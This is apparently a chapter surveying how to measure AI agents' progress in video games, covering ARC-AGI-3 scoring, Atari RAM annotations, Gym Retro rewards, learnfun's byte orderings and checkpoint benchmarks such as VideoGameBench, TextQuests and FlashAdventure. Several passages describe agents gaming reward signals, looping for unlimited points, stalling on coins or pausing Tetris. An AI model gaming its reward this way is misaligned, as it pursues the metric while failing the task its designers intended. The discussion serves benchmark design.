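An agent that matches the baseline gets 100 per cent. With twice as many actions it gets 25 per cent, and with ten times as many 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, since only actions in the game count, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. (The paper's text gives 115 per cent as the most that a level can earn, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132.)

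Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the first three of five levels can therefore score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent, however quickly it played them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Repeating an action in a loop earns nothing under this rule, and it lowers the score for the current level if the agent later completes that level. In official tests, the Foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

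The rule mixes progress with efficiency, however. Suppose one agent finishes two of five levels at human pace and then gets stuck, while another finishes all five but takes four times as many actions as the human baseline. The first scores 3/15, or 20 per cent. The second gets a sixteenth of the credit for each level, so it scores 6.25 per cent. This ranking may suit the Foundation, which wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, but it is wrong as a measure of progress. A plain count of completed levels would reverse it.

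### Results on ARC-AGI-3

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, the highest of the leading models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 per cent when the Foundation analysed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Much of the later improvement depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got beyond the first level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with a harness that retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard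 harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 per cent with the same kind of harness. The Foundation also runs a competition on a separate private set of games, and announced its results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. According to the runner-up's own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, it finished 1.40 points behind the winner among 4,923 teams.

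### Why the rule does not carry over to Atari

One formula works for every game in ARC-AGI-3 because people did the work specific to each game beforehand. Developers wrote a win condition for each level, and 486 testers made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. When too few testers could finish a game, it went back to its developer for changes.

Atari researchers have to work with the games as they are. In Montezuma's Revenge, the formula would be easy to apply because researchers would only need to record how many actions people take. With three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, an agent that finished the first at human pace would get a sixth of the credit. In Kangaroo, researchers would also have to choose a value for *n*, and in Pitfall!, they would first have to invent the levels.

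## Reading progress from console memory

A game program has to track the player's position to draw the next frame, so the console's RAM must contain that position. An evaluator can read it, along with values such as the level and the inventory, while the agent sees only the screen. The reading is exact because it involves no image recognition, and it takes very little computation because it only requires looking up a few numbers per frame.

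Memory also allows partial credit where a level count gives none. In Kangaroo, it records a higher vertical position for an agent that dies one ladder short of the baby than for one that never leaves the bottom floor.

Someone has to decode the bytes first, though. *OCAtari* (2023), which presents a method for extracting objects from Atari games, explains that many games pack several quantities into one byte, such as an object's type, orientation and offset from a reference point. RAM also holds only the game's current state. This includes the room the player is in, but a game rarely needs to store a list of all the rooms visited, so an evaluator who wants to count rooms has to keep a log.

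### The Atari Annotated RAM Interface

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) published state annotations for 22 games, called the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI). They found the addresses of important variables in commented disassemblies, which are cartridges' machine code translated back into readable instructions, with hobbyists' comments explaining how the programs work. After verifying the addresses, they wrote a wrapper, a layer of software around the ALE that reads the variables after every frame and returns their values under readable names.

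An example frame in the University of Stuttgart's *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge* has 15 such labels. They show Panama Joe in room 15 of level 0, with one life left and no items. Other labels give his coordinates and direction, the coordinates of two enemies and the state of the room. Three labels hold the score.

Anand and colleagues sort the variables into five groups.

| Category | Variables | Examples |
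|---|---|---|
| Position of the player's character | 39 | Panama Joe's coordinates |
| Positions of small objects | 27 | Ball in Pong, torpedo in Seaquest |
| Positions of other objects | 124 | Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 49 | Oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | Bricks in Breakout, room number in Montezuma's Revenge |

(The paper gives a total of 308, one less than the sum of the categories, because its figures for Asteroids add up to 42 but it prints 41.)

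Most of the variables are positions. The "miscellaneous" category includes the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge, which matters more for progress in that game than almost anything else.

Coverage is also uneven. Asteroids has 41 variables, 30 of them positions of other objects. Pitfall has five, two for the player's character and three for other objects, so the labels don't record which of the 255 rooms the player is in or how much treasure is left. Q*bert also has five, none of which records the colours of the cubes. But Breakout has a variable for each block, so one can calculate exactly how much of the wall is gone. Most of the ALE's games have no labels. Of the seven games with a reported case of looping, only Q*bert is among the 22 that do.

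These gaps mattered less for the original purpose, which was to test what neural networks learn about a game rather than to measure how well anyone played. The network first learns to turn each screen into 256 numbers without seeing the labels. The researchers then freeze it and train linear classifiers to predict each variable from those numbers. If a classifier can predict where the ball is, the numbers encode its position.

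It even leaves out some of the information that a progress measure would need most. The researchers drop any variable with an entropy below 0.6, meaning it hardly changes in the frames they collected. If the agent never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the room number is constant, so they drop it.

Even a correct address can be awkward to use. To draw a box around the skull in Montezuma's Revenge, the Stuttgart researchers had to work out by hand that they should add 35 to one stored coordinate and subtract 65 from the other. They also tried to label recorded human games by replaying the players' actions in the emulator. The labels stayed correct to the end in only four of 28 episodes and were wrong from the start in nine, presumably because the replay had drifted from the original game. An evaluator should therefore save the memory values while the game is running, since a list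 of actions may not be enough to recover them later.

### A progress function for Montezuma's Revenge

Suppose a researcher wants to turn level, room and inventory into a measure of progress. The room number can't be used directly, because rooms are not numbered in the order a player reaches them. The code of plangym, a library of game environments for planning research, contains this map of the 24 rooms in a level:

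| Row | Col. 0 | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 | Col. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| 1 | | | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | |
| 2 | | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Joe starts in room 1. When he leaves room 15 through the floor, the code raises the level by one and puts him back in room 1, so room 15 must be the treasure room. Room 23 has the highest number but lies at the opposite end of the bottom row.

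One simple option is to count how many steps on this grid separate Joe from the treasure:

*d* = column + (3 − row)

The starting room has *d* = 4 + 3 = 7. The progress function could then be

*F* = 100*ℓ* + 10(7 − *d*) + *wk*

where *ℓ* is the level, counted from 0, *k* is the number of keys Joe is holding and *w* is the value of a key. (In plangym's code, three bits of byte 65 stand for keys.) Without keys, *F* is 0 at the start, 70 in the treasure room and 100 at the beginning of the next level.

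In two invented runs, Joe picks up the key in the first room and opens a door with it, which uses up the key. In run A, he then goes left to room 0, climbs down to room 4 and loses his last life. In run B, he goes right to room 2, climbs down to room 6, continues to room 7, picks up another key and loses his last life.

| Stage | Run A | *F* if *w* = 5 | *F* if *w* = 40 | Run B | *F* if *w* = 5 | *F* if *w* = 40 |
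|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, no key | 0 | 0 | Room 1, no key | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Room 1, one key | 5 | 40 | Room 1, one key | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | Room 0, no key | 10 | 10 | Room 2, no key | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | Room 4, no key | 20 | 20 | Room 6, no key | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Run over | | | Room 7, one key | −5 | 30 |

If a key is worth 5, run A finishes ahead by 20 to −5. If it is worth 40, run B finishes ahead by 30 to 20. The order changes when *w* passes 30. With *w* = 40, *F* also drops from 40 to 10 when Joe opens the left-hand door in run A, although he needed the key to open a door. If the researcher used the highest value in each run instead of the last one, the two runs would tie at 40.

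All the numbers in the table come from correct readings of the same variables. The disagreement comes from choices that a person had to make:

| Part of the measure | Read from memory | Chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Level number | A level is worth 100 |
| Room | Room number | Room 15 is the goal, grid steps measure distance, and a step is worth 10 |
| Inventory | Items that Joe holds | Keys count, swords and torches do not, and a key is worth *w* |
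| Whole run | Values at each frame | The last value counts, not the highest |

Some of these choices are easy to defend, such as making the Treasure Chamber the goal, since the publisher's rules do the same. The distance is harder to defend, because it ignores walls and locked doors. Room 8 is only two steps from the treasure on the grid, so *F* gives 50 out of 70 for reaching it. But plangym's "death_room_8" setting, which is on by default, ends a run as soon as Joe enters that room. Run B looks like a detour on the grid, but a player may need the key in room 7 to open a door further on. A researcher could improve the function by adding the passages and which keys open which doors, but that would mean writing down much of the solution to the game.

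Even the crude function improves on the score by not rewarding repetition. If Joe walks in a circle and comes back to the same room with the same items, *F* returns to its old value. An agent that stays in the treasure room to collect jewels forever remains at 70, while the points counter, which is also in memory, keeps rising.

### State and value

The claim that byte 65 holds the inventory needs a different kind of support from the claim that a key is worth half as much as a room, because the first is about the game's state and the second is about value. Gym Retro's *Game Integration*, a guide to preparing games for agents, recommends checking an address by changing the number stored there and seeing whether the game changes as expected. If the number of lives goes up in memory but the player still dies at the usual time, the address probably contains a copy. No comparable experiment on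 the console would settle whether *w* should be 5 or 40.

People often label what a game's memory stores without ranking any of it. Data Crystal's *Adventure (Atari 2600)/RAM map*, written by hobbyists, lists the addresses that store the player's room and position, the object carried, and the dragons' rooms and positions. The list doesn't indicate which object is worth carrying or where to take it.

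*Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer* (Saadat and Zhao, 2024) used annotations to let an agent play either side of a two-player game. Its agents read RAM and trained against copies of themselves, but both players receive the same 128 bytes. Saadat and Zhao therefore annotated the bytes for each player's position, score and lives, and swapped them so that the second player would see the game as if it were the first. The swap didn't require knowing which positions were good. They drew on AtariARI for four of their ten game environments.

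A few variables can be used almost directly to rank states by progress. A level number normally goes up only when the player finishes something, and each missing brick in Breakout is a small step towards clearing the wall. But for most other variables, such as coordinates, there is no reason to assume a larger number is better.

### Gym Retro and the Sonic contest

Gym Retro is a platform that turns old console games into training environments. Its full release, described in OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), raised the number of publicly available games from about 100 to over 1,000, including games for the Atari 2600 and several Sega and Nintendo consoles.

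Its files separate state from value quite neatly. For each game, a file called data.json lists variables with their memory addresses and formats. Another, scenario.json, defines the reward and the end of an episode. By default, the reward at each step is based on changes in the chosen variables:

*r*ₜ = Σ *c*ᵥ(*v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁)

The sum is over the variables *v* in the scenario, and *c*ᵥ is the weight of *v*. The scenario can set a separate weight for decreases. In the guide's example for the space shooter Airstriker, data.json lists the score, the lives and whether the game is over. The scenario gives the score a weight of 1 and uses the other two variables to detect the end of the game. A researcher can load a different scenario without changing the list of variables, so one set of annotations can support several definitions of progress.

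The guide acknowledges that choosing the reward is hard. Ideally, an agent would get one point for beating the game and nothing for anything else, but existing algorithms could not learn from such a rare reward, so the guide often recommends the score. It warns that some games let a player collect unlimited points in a loop, and that the alternatives to score in those games are "often very game specific". While developing the platform, OpenAI saw agents loop in games including Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance.

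In a contest that OpenAI ran in 2018, agents played unfamiliar levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and earned reward for horizontal progress through the level. This works reasonably well because the levels mostly run from left to right, and running back and forth gains nothing overall. But when the route turns back on itself, an agent has to lose some reward to get closer to the exit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the route turns so often that horizontal distance would be almost useless as a reward.

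The guide also describes how memory readings can be wrong. Some games store each digit of the score separately or update the digits over several frames. If someone assumes that a score takes up four bytes when it takes up two, the readings may look fine until a later level, when the game uses the neighbouring bytes for something else and the score reading suddenly jumps. The guide recommends testing a reward by playing several levels in a row, particularly if the reward doesn't use the score.

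OpenAI's *Gym Retro* repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026. The Farama Foundation hosts a version called Stable Retro, whose *Game Integration* guide still uses the same two files, so the annotations remain usable.

### Achievements written by players

RetroAchievements is a website where volunteers add achievements to old games. An achievement is a condition on values in memory, which the emulator checks while someone plays. For example, a volunteer could define an achievement for reaching the fifth level using the byte that stores the level number. Achievements are therefore a ready-made source of milestones from people who know the games well.

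In the forum post *Achievements for Atari 2600 games*, the volunteer meleu announced that the site had begun to cover the console. Among the first few games, meleu had written the achievements for Seaquest and another volunteer had written those for Pitfall. A determined player can therefore find useful bytes even in a game for which AtariARI has only five variables.

But an achievement only has to be fun or difficult, not bring the player closer to the end. One forum reply jokingly suggested an achievement for starting E.T. and quitting immediately, which the emulator could detect as reliably as a rescue. To measure progress with a set of achievements, a researcher would have to remove the ones that reward unusual feats, order the rest and decide how much each is worth.

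### Progress towards a chosen target

Two benchmarks from 2026 use game state to grade current AI models. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 34 browser games, including versions of Breakout and Pac-Man, and wrote 170 tasks for them. They added code to each game that passes variables such as score, level, coordinates or coins directly to the evaluator. They object to benchmarks that read the screen with text recognition or ask another model to judge the play, because both methods introduce errors.

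Each task has a starting value *b*, a target *τ* and a quantity *q*, which is either one variable or a sum of several. If *q*ₘₐₓ is the highest value in the run, then

progress = (*q*ₘₐₓ − *b*) / (*τ* − *b*), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the task is to collect 20 coins and an agent gets 12, its progress is 60 per cent. An agent has up to 100 actions per task. When it loses its last life, the game restarts, and the agent can try again with its remaining actions and keeps its best result.

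The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, completed 21.2 per cent of the tasks, but with this partial credit it averaged 41.9 per cent progress. A student who had never seen the games reached 64.1 per cent, and another who had practised reached 82.6 per cent. Two people are too few for a reliable human standard, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study. The measurements seem stable. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of four agents, the standard deviation of each agent's average progress was about one percentage point or less.

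The percentage still depends on the choice of task. If the target were 40 coins instead of 20, the same play would earn 30 per cent. If *q* is the game's score, an agent can reach the target by looping. The researchers also had to design the 233 variables by hand, about seven per game. At that rate, 60 Atari games would need roughly 410. That work is manageable, especially since AtariARI already covers part of it, so agreeing on targets is the larger obstacle.

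Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, use a similar rule to test how well models play when the game keeps running while they think. Their benchmark, published in October, is called RealtimeBench and has 180 tasks in six types of game. The score of an episode is

*q* = 100 × min(*p*/*R*, 1)

where *p* is the highest progress in the episode and *R* is a fixed target for that type of game.

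| Game type | Measure of progress | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | Furthest horizontal position | 3,200 pixels |
| Snake | Food collected | 85 |
| Tetris | Lines cleared | 260 |
| Temple, an obstacle course | Points | 130,000 |
| River, a steering and shooting game | Points | 11,000 |
| Bird | Pipes cleared | 25 |

The formula is the same for every game, but each row contains two decisions specific to that game. In Temple and River, the researchers fell back on points. They note that a score of 100 means reaching the target, not necessarily winning, and that the common scale doesn't make the games equally difficult.

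Some differences in the benchmark's scores are too large to depend on the exact targets. GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, averages 43.9 when the game pauses while it responds and 1.5 when it doesn't. Smaller differences are less secure. In the live games, StartLux 27B has the highest average, 16.62, ahead of Clef 27B with 16.34. StartLux is much better at Tetris, so a higher Tetris target would lower its average more. With a target of 300 lines instead of 260, Clef would lead by about 16.2 to 15.9, provided that neither model cleared more than 260 lines in any game.

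## Taking the measure of progress from human play

For GameWorld and RealtimeBench, researchers had to decide for every game which variable to track and what value it should reach. People who know a game make similar decisions when they play it, such as climbing towards the baby in Kangaroo or carrying the key to the door in Montezuma's Revenge. A recording of their play might therefore contain enough information to build a progress measure, and the same procedure could then work for every game that has a recording.

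Each game still needs its own recording, but making one takes far less expertise than annotating the game's memory by hand, and players have already posted complete walkthroughs of many popular games online. The player also doesn't have to state the goal or turn it into a formula.

### Learnfun: finding the bytes that go up

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents learnfun, a program that derives a measure of progress from a short recording. The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, but the program is real and the paper defines the method exactly.

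Learnfun works with the Nintendo Entertainment System, which has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose RAM, sixteen times as much as the Atari 2600. A person plays for a minute or so while the computer records the button presses. An emulator then replays the recording and saves all the bytes after each frame. Learnfun doesn't use the picture or the sound, and it has no information about what any byte means. The method relies on the assumption that winning makes some value in memory rise, such as the score, the level number or the player's position.

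A single byte often isn't enough. Super Mario Bros. divides its levels into worlds, and after world 1-4 the player goes on to world 2-1. The level number drops from 4 to 1 at that point, although the player has advanced. The world number never drops, but it stays the same for four levels at a time. Learnfun therefore compares pairs, or longer lists, in the way a dictionary compares words. With *w* for the world and *l* for the level,

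(*w*₁, *l*₁) < (*w*₂, *l*₂) if *w*₁ < *w*₂, or if *w*₁ = *w*₂ and *l*₁ < *l*₂

so that (1, 4) comes before (2, 1). Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering. It also copes with scores that are too large for one byte, since the high byte can come first in the list and the low byte second.

There are a great many possible lists of bytes, and Murphy sets three conditions for a useful one:

- The list is valid if no snapshot ranks below the one before it.
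- It is tight if every byte in it decides at least one comparison. That is, somewhere in the recording the byte rises between two neighbouring snapshots while all the bytes ahead of it in the list stay the same. Without this condition, the list would fill up with bytes that never change.
- It is maximal if nothing more can go on the end without breaking one of the other two conditions.

To build such a list, learnfun starts with an empty one and looks for bytes to add. It only needs to check neighbouring snapshots that are tied, meaning they agree on every byte already in the list. A byte qualifies if it never falls between tied snapshots and rises between at least one pair of them. Learnfun adds a randomly chosen qualifying byte and repeats the search until no byte qualifies.

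### A worked example with three bytes

Suppose a game had only three bytes of memory and the recording produced four snapshots. The column names are for the reader, since learnfun would receive only the numbers.

| Snapshot | World | Level | Frame counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

At first the list is empty, so every pair of neighbouring snapshots counts as tied. The level falls from 4 to 1 between snapshots 2 and 3, which rules it out. The world rises once and never falls, and the frame counter rises every time, so learnfun picks one of these two.

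If learnfun picks the world first, snapshots 1 and 2 are still tied, and so are 3 and 4. The level and the frame counter both rise within each pair, so adding either one breaks the remaining ties and completes the list as (world, level) or (world, counter). The level's fall from 4 to 1 no longer matters, because those two snapshots are already ordered by world. If learnfun picks the frame counter first, no ties are left and the list is (counter).

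A person would choose the ordering (world, level), but (counter), which measures only how long the game has been running, meets all three conditions just as well.

### Slicing and weighting

Orderings that hold for a whole recording are often poor. Mario sometimes steps back to get around an obstacle, so his position can't be used as a byte that never falls. Murphy shows a 43-byte ordering from a 4,000-frame recording of Super Mario Bros. It stays flat for long stretches and rises mostly between levels, when the player has no control. He suspects that those bytes are timers.

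Learnfun therefore also works on slices of the recording. It skips everything before the first button press, when the memory still holds start-up values, and generates 50 orderings from all the remaining snapshots. It generates three more from each tenth of the recording, to catch sections with unusual aims such as a swimming level. It also generates some from snapshots spread evenly through the recording, for example every hundredth one, so that a short step backwards is less likely to matter. Murphy thought these widely spaced snapshots gave the best results, though he judged by eye from graphs.

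An ordering that fits one slice can fail badly on the rest, so learnfun gives each one a weight. It collects all the values that the ordering takes during the recording, removes duplicates and sorts them. The value fraction of a snapshot is its position in the sorted list, counted from 0, divided by the length of the list. The weight adds up the changes in this fraction from each snapshot to the next, and everything in between cancels:

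weight = value fraction at the end − value fraction at the start

Learnfun sets negative weights to zero, which switches the ordering off.

In the example, a slice with only snapshots 1 and 2 could produce the ordering (level), because the level rises from 3 to 4. Over the whole recording, the level goes 3, 4, 1, 2. Its value fraction starts at 2/4 and ends at 1/4, so the weight is −0.25 and learnfun discards the ordering. An early version of Murphy's code mistakenly treated the starting fraction as zero, which would have given this ordering a weight of 0.25. The program played much better after he fixed this.

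However, the weighting doesn't identify the clock. The orderings (world, level), (world, counter) and (counter) all start at 0 and end at 3/4, so each has a weight of 0.75.

Murphy used the orderings to choose moves, but they could also be used to grade a finished run. A natural grade would be the average value fraction of the last snapshot. For example, one agent might stand still on level 1-3 until the counter reaches 40, while another might reach level 2-1 with the counter still at 10.

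| Ordering | Agent that stands still | Agent that reaches 2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| (world, level) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (world, counter) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (counter) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The agent that did nothing wins. Real recordings contain many more bytes, so the clock would usually matter less than it does here, but Murphy did run into this problem. Frame counters and a byte that tracks the position in the music made waiting look like progress.

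### Which Nintendo games it could play

A second program, playfun, uses the weighted orderings to play. It keeps 40 possible continuations of the game in memory, tries short sequences of button presses followed by these continuations, and prefers the sequences after which the orderings rise. Computing 16 seconds of play takes about an hour. Murphy developed the programs on Super Mario Bros. and ran them on six other games with the same settings.

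| Game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finished 1-1 every time and 1-2 consistently, but kept losing lives in 1-3 |
| Adventure Island | Finished several levels |
| Bubble Bobble | Reached level 5, although the recording stopped at the start of level 4 |
| Pac-Man | Died on the first level with 13 dots left |
| The Karate Kid | Reached the last round of the opening tournament and lost |
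| Tetris | Cleared no lines |
| Color a Dinosaur | Coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random |

With a recording of only a minute or so, a program got further than the recording itself in Bubble Bobble and The Karate Kid, which is impressive. But a good result required both a sensible measure and a successful search, so we can't judge from the table exactly how good the measure was. In Pac-Man, for example, the score was a reasonable thing to pursue, but the search failed because none of its continuations reached the distant dots.

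In Tetris, the measure was probably at fault. Placing a piece earns a few points, so playfun stacked pieces as fast as it could and didn't try to complete lines. Just before the game ended, it paused and never resumed. The score also caused trouble in world 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., where Mario would jump onto a ledge with four coins and stay there, jumping against a wall until time ran out. After Murphy corrected the weights, Mario took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

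The Karate Kid shows a limit of the basic assumption. The player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun tracks only values that rise.

### What would change on the Atari

An Atari game with a countdown clock would also have a byte that falls, and the assumption can help in this case. If the third byte in the worked example ran 40, 30, 20, 10, it would never qualify for the list. The only possible ordering from the whole recording would then be (world, level), which is correct. But if the aim of a game were to finish with as much time left as possible, learnfun could not represent that aim. What matters is how the value changes in memory, which may not match the screen, since a game may show the time remaining while it stores the time elapsed.

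Murphy suggests letting each byte have its own direction, so that an enemy's falling health could count as progress. He warns that this makes it easier to find orderings that fit a recording by accident. It would also let the countdown clock count as progress again, because a clock that falls steadily from the first frame to the last would get as much weight as the level number.

Murphy tested only Nintendo games, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried learnfun on the Atari. The method should transfer, since the ALE gives access to the RAM. But Atari programmers often packed several quantities into one byte, so a change in an object's direction could hide a change in something more important. Murphy mentions in passing the idea of ordering single bits instead of bytes, which might help.

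Some Atari games would fit the assumption badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the room number goes up and down along any sensible route, so it would seldom make a useful ordering. The level number would help only if the recording went past the first level. The score rises reliably. In any game where points never go down, the bytes of the score form a valid ordering, and Murphy thought the score might be part of all his orderings for Super Mario Bros. A looping Kangaroo agent would do well on such orderings, though its credit would have a ceiling because learnfun treats every value above the highest one in the recording as 1. Whether looping still earned more credit than playing as intended would depend on how many other orderings the recording produced.

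### VideoGameBench: images from a walkthrough

Another approach is to take images from a person's playthrough and check which of them an agent reaches. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1990s Game Boy and MS-DOS games. The test set has seven public games and three secret ones. Models receive the screen image and a description of the aim and controls, but have no access to the game's memory.

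For each game, the researchers found a complete walkthrough on YouTube and chose checkpoints in it, such as the end of a level. Each checkpoint consists of an image and the time it appears in the video. A program converts the image into a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that is nearly the same for images that look alike. While the agent plays, the program hashes every frame and counts how many bits differ from each checkpoint's hash. By default, a frame matches a checkpoint if fewer than 12 bits differ.

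The score depends on the furthest checkpoint that the agent has reached. If that checkpoint appears at time *t* in a walkthrough of length *T*, then

score = 100 × *t*/*T*

In Kirby's Dream Land, the walkthrough takes about 19 minutes and reaches the first checkpoint, a star that carries Kirby onwards, after 55 seconds, so an agent that gets there scores 4.8 per cent. Looping adds nothing to this score, just as it adds nothing to a level count.

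The best models in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48 per cent over the ten games, all of it from the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land. GPT-4o scored 0.09 per cent for obtaining its first Pokémon in Pokémon Crystal, and the other four models scored zero. In a smaller version with three games that pause while the model thinks, the best score was 1.6 per cent, again from that Kirby checkpoint. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

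The checkpoints were too far apart to distinguish between such weak models, so Zhang and colleagues also compared each agent's furthest position with the videos by hand. On the seven public games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.07 per cent, GPT-4o 1.05 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.00. GPT-4o moved from a distant third to just ahead of Gemini, partly because of Civilization, where the researchers consider the estimates very noisy. Civilization's only automatic checkpoint is winning the game, so its automatic score can't show partial progress.

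### TextQuests: finishing without a full score

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints directly with a game's own points. It used 25 text adventures from Infocom, which published such games in the 1980s. The player reads descriptions and types commands, and people may need more than 30 hours to finish a game.

Phan and colleagues consider the points awarded in the games a weak guide to progress, because designers often used them to encourage exploration or replaying. The researchers labelled the puzzles and events that a player must complete to finish each game. An agent's progress is the highest percentage of these checkpoints it has completed at any point in a run.

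The researchers plotted both measures along an optimal walkthrough and found that checkpoint progress followed the advance through the game more closely than points did. They also compared final results and found that a run of Moonmist or The Witness can reach 100 per cent progress without the maximum score. Such a run would count as unfinished if completion required every point.

Looping agents have the opposite problem, and we can't tell from the comparison how common they are in text adventures. But it shows that the two measures can diverge in games whose designers planned the scoring with some care.

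Checkpoints also gave useful partial credit. Without hints, none of the 22 models finished any of the 25 games, so a count of finished games would have been zero for all of them. Their average progress ranged from 4.8 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 37.8 per cent for GPT-5. With the official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 70.0 per cent and finished five games. The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Also with hints, Grok 4 made slightly more progress than Claude Opus 4, 61.4 per cent to 60.5, but finished three games where Opus finished four. (As with VideoGameBench, newer models have appeared since.)

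### FlashAdventure: agreeing on the milestones

A person who chooses checkpoints from a walkthrough can choose badly. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, tries to reduce this risk. Three of the researchers independently went through each game's full walkthrough and dropped any milestone they didn't agree on. Each milestone also had to be indispensable to the story. 27 of the games ended up with 4 to 12 milestones, 6.7 on average.

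The researchers estimate that picking and checking the milestones of one game takes 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, if suitable walkthroughs existed, one person could cover 60 Atari games in 10 to 15 hours, and three independent readers would need 30 to 45 hours in total.

To find out which milestones an agent has reached, a second AI agent takes over the game where the first one stopped. It can check things that are not on the screen without access to the game's memory, for instance by opening a notebook to see how many suspects the player has found. In 300 episodes, it agreed with human judges 94 per cent of the time. It made more mistakes when it had to count many items at once. The researchers doubt that the method would suit fast action games, which include most Atari games, because moving the character to look around can change the result.

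The best agent finished only two of the 34 games. Thirteen human participants finished 97 per cent of their games, taking 1,142 actions on average. When the researchers applied the agents' limit of 1,000 actions, the human success rate fell to 51 per cent, but participants still completed 79 per cent of the milestones. The milestones therefore measured progress in many human runs that got most of the way through a game without finishing it.

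For the other seven games, which are simulations, the researchers didn't define milestones. Instead, they divided the score shown on the screen by the maximum. This produced strange results in Sort the Court, where the player answers requests from a king's subjects. A cut-down version of their agent, which only looked for clues and had no part for solving problems, scored 83 per cent even though it did not succeed. It scored between 2 and 67 per cent in the four other games where the researchers tested it. There is little reason to expect a percentage of points to mean the same thing as a percentage of milestones, though the two may look the same in a table.

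### Alternative routes

All these methods depend on a person having taken the route that other players should take. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by using games whose stories pass through fixed points. In Pokémon Red, a player can wander almost anywhere but still has to defeat certain opponents, and the screen looks the same at those moments whatever happened before. Similarly, *FlashAdventure* excludes fully open-ended stories.

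Good players of an Atari game may take different paths. In Pitfall!, for example, they can hunt for treasure in many orders. If the recorded player runs left, an agent that runs right may collect just as much treasure without ever reaching a checkpoint.

One remedy is to collect several walkthroughs and keep only what they have in common. This avoids penalizing agents that take another route, but it also removes partial credit, since two routes through Montezuma's Revenge might share little more than the first room and the treasure room. A better list would allow alternatives, such as "one of these two keys", but its writer would have to understand the maze well enough to identify them.

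The order of the milestones matters too. For many of its games, the FlashAdventure judge checks the milestones one by one and stops at the first that is missing. An agent that completed five of six milestones, missing only the second, would get one sixth of the credit. That is harsh if players can complete them in any order. The Witness has as many as 30 endings, so anyone writing a checkpoint list for it has to decide which of them count as finishing the game.

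### Checkpoints that look alike

Image matching works only if the checkpoint looks different from earlier parts of the game, which is a serious problem in Breakout. Suppose a walkthrough has a checkpoint when the second wall appears, halfway through the video. That screen is almost identical to the opening one, apart from the score at the top. An agent that never hits a brick would match it on the first frame and be credited with 50 per cent progress. Kangaroo's repeating levels and the many similar jungle screens in Pitfall! could cause false matches in the same way.

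The comparison can also be too strict or miss an important detail. In Kirby's Dream Land, the agent may reach a checkpoint with more or less health than the player in the video, which changes the health bar. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, only a small picture of a textbook marks the end of a level, so the screen barely changes. Zhang and colleagues let users adjust the threshold for each checkpoint, used a threshold of 6 to 8 bits for Kirby, and plan to compare selected parts of the screen. Selecting the score display in Breakout would mean measuring points again. In other games, reading the level number from memory would avoid many false matches, but someone would have to annotate that byte.

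### Time spent and distance covered

A share of walkthrough time is easy to calculate, but a passage that takes a long time does not always bring the player much closer to the goal. In the Pokémon Crystal walkthrough, beating the third gym leader in the Kanto region adds 7.2 percentage points to the score, while beating the eighth adds only 1.7. The third may be harder to reach, but the difference may also come from the player stopping to train.

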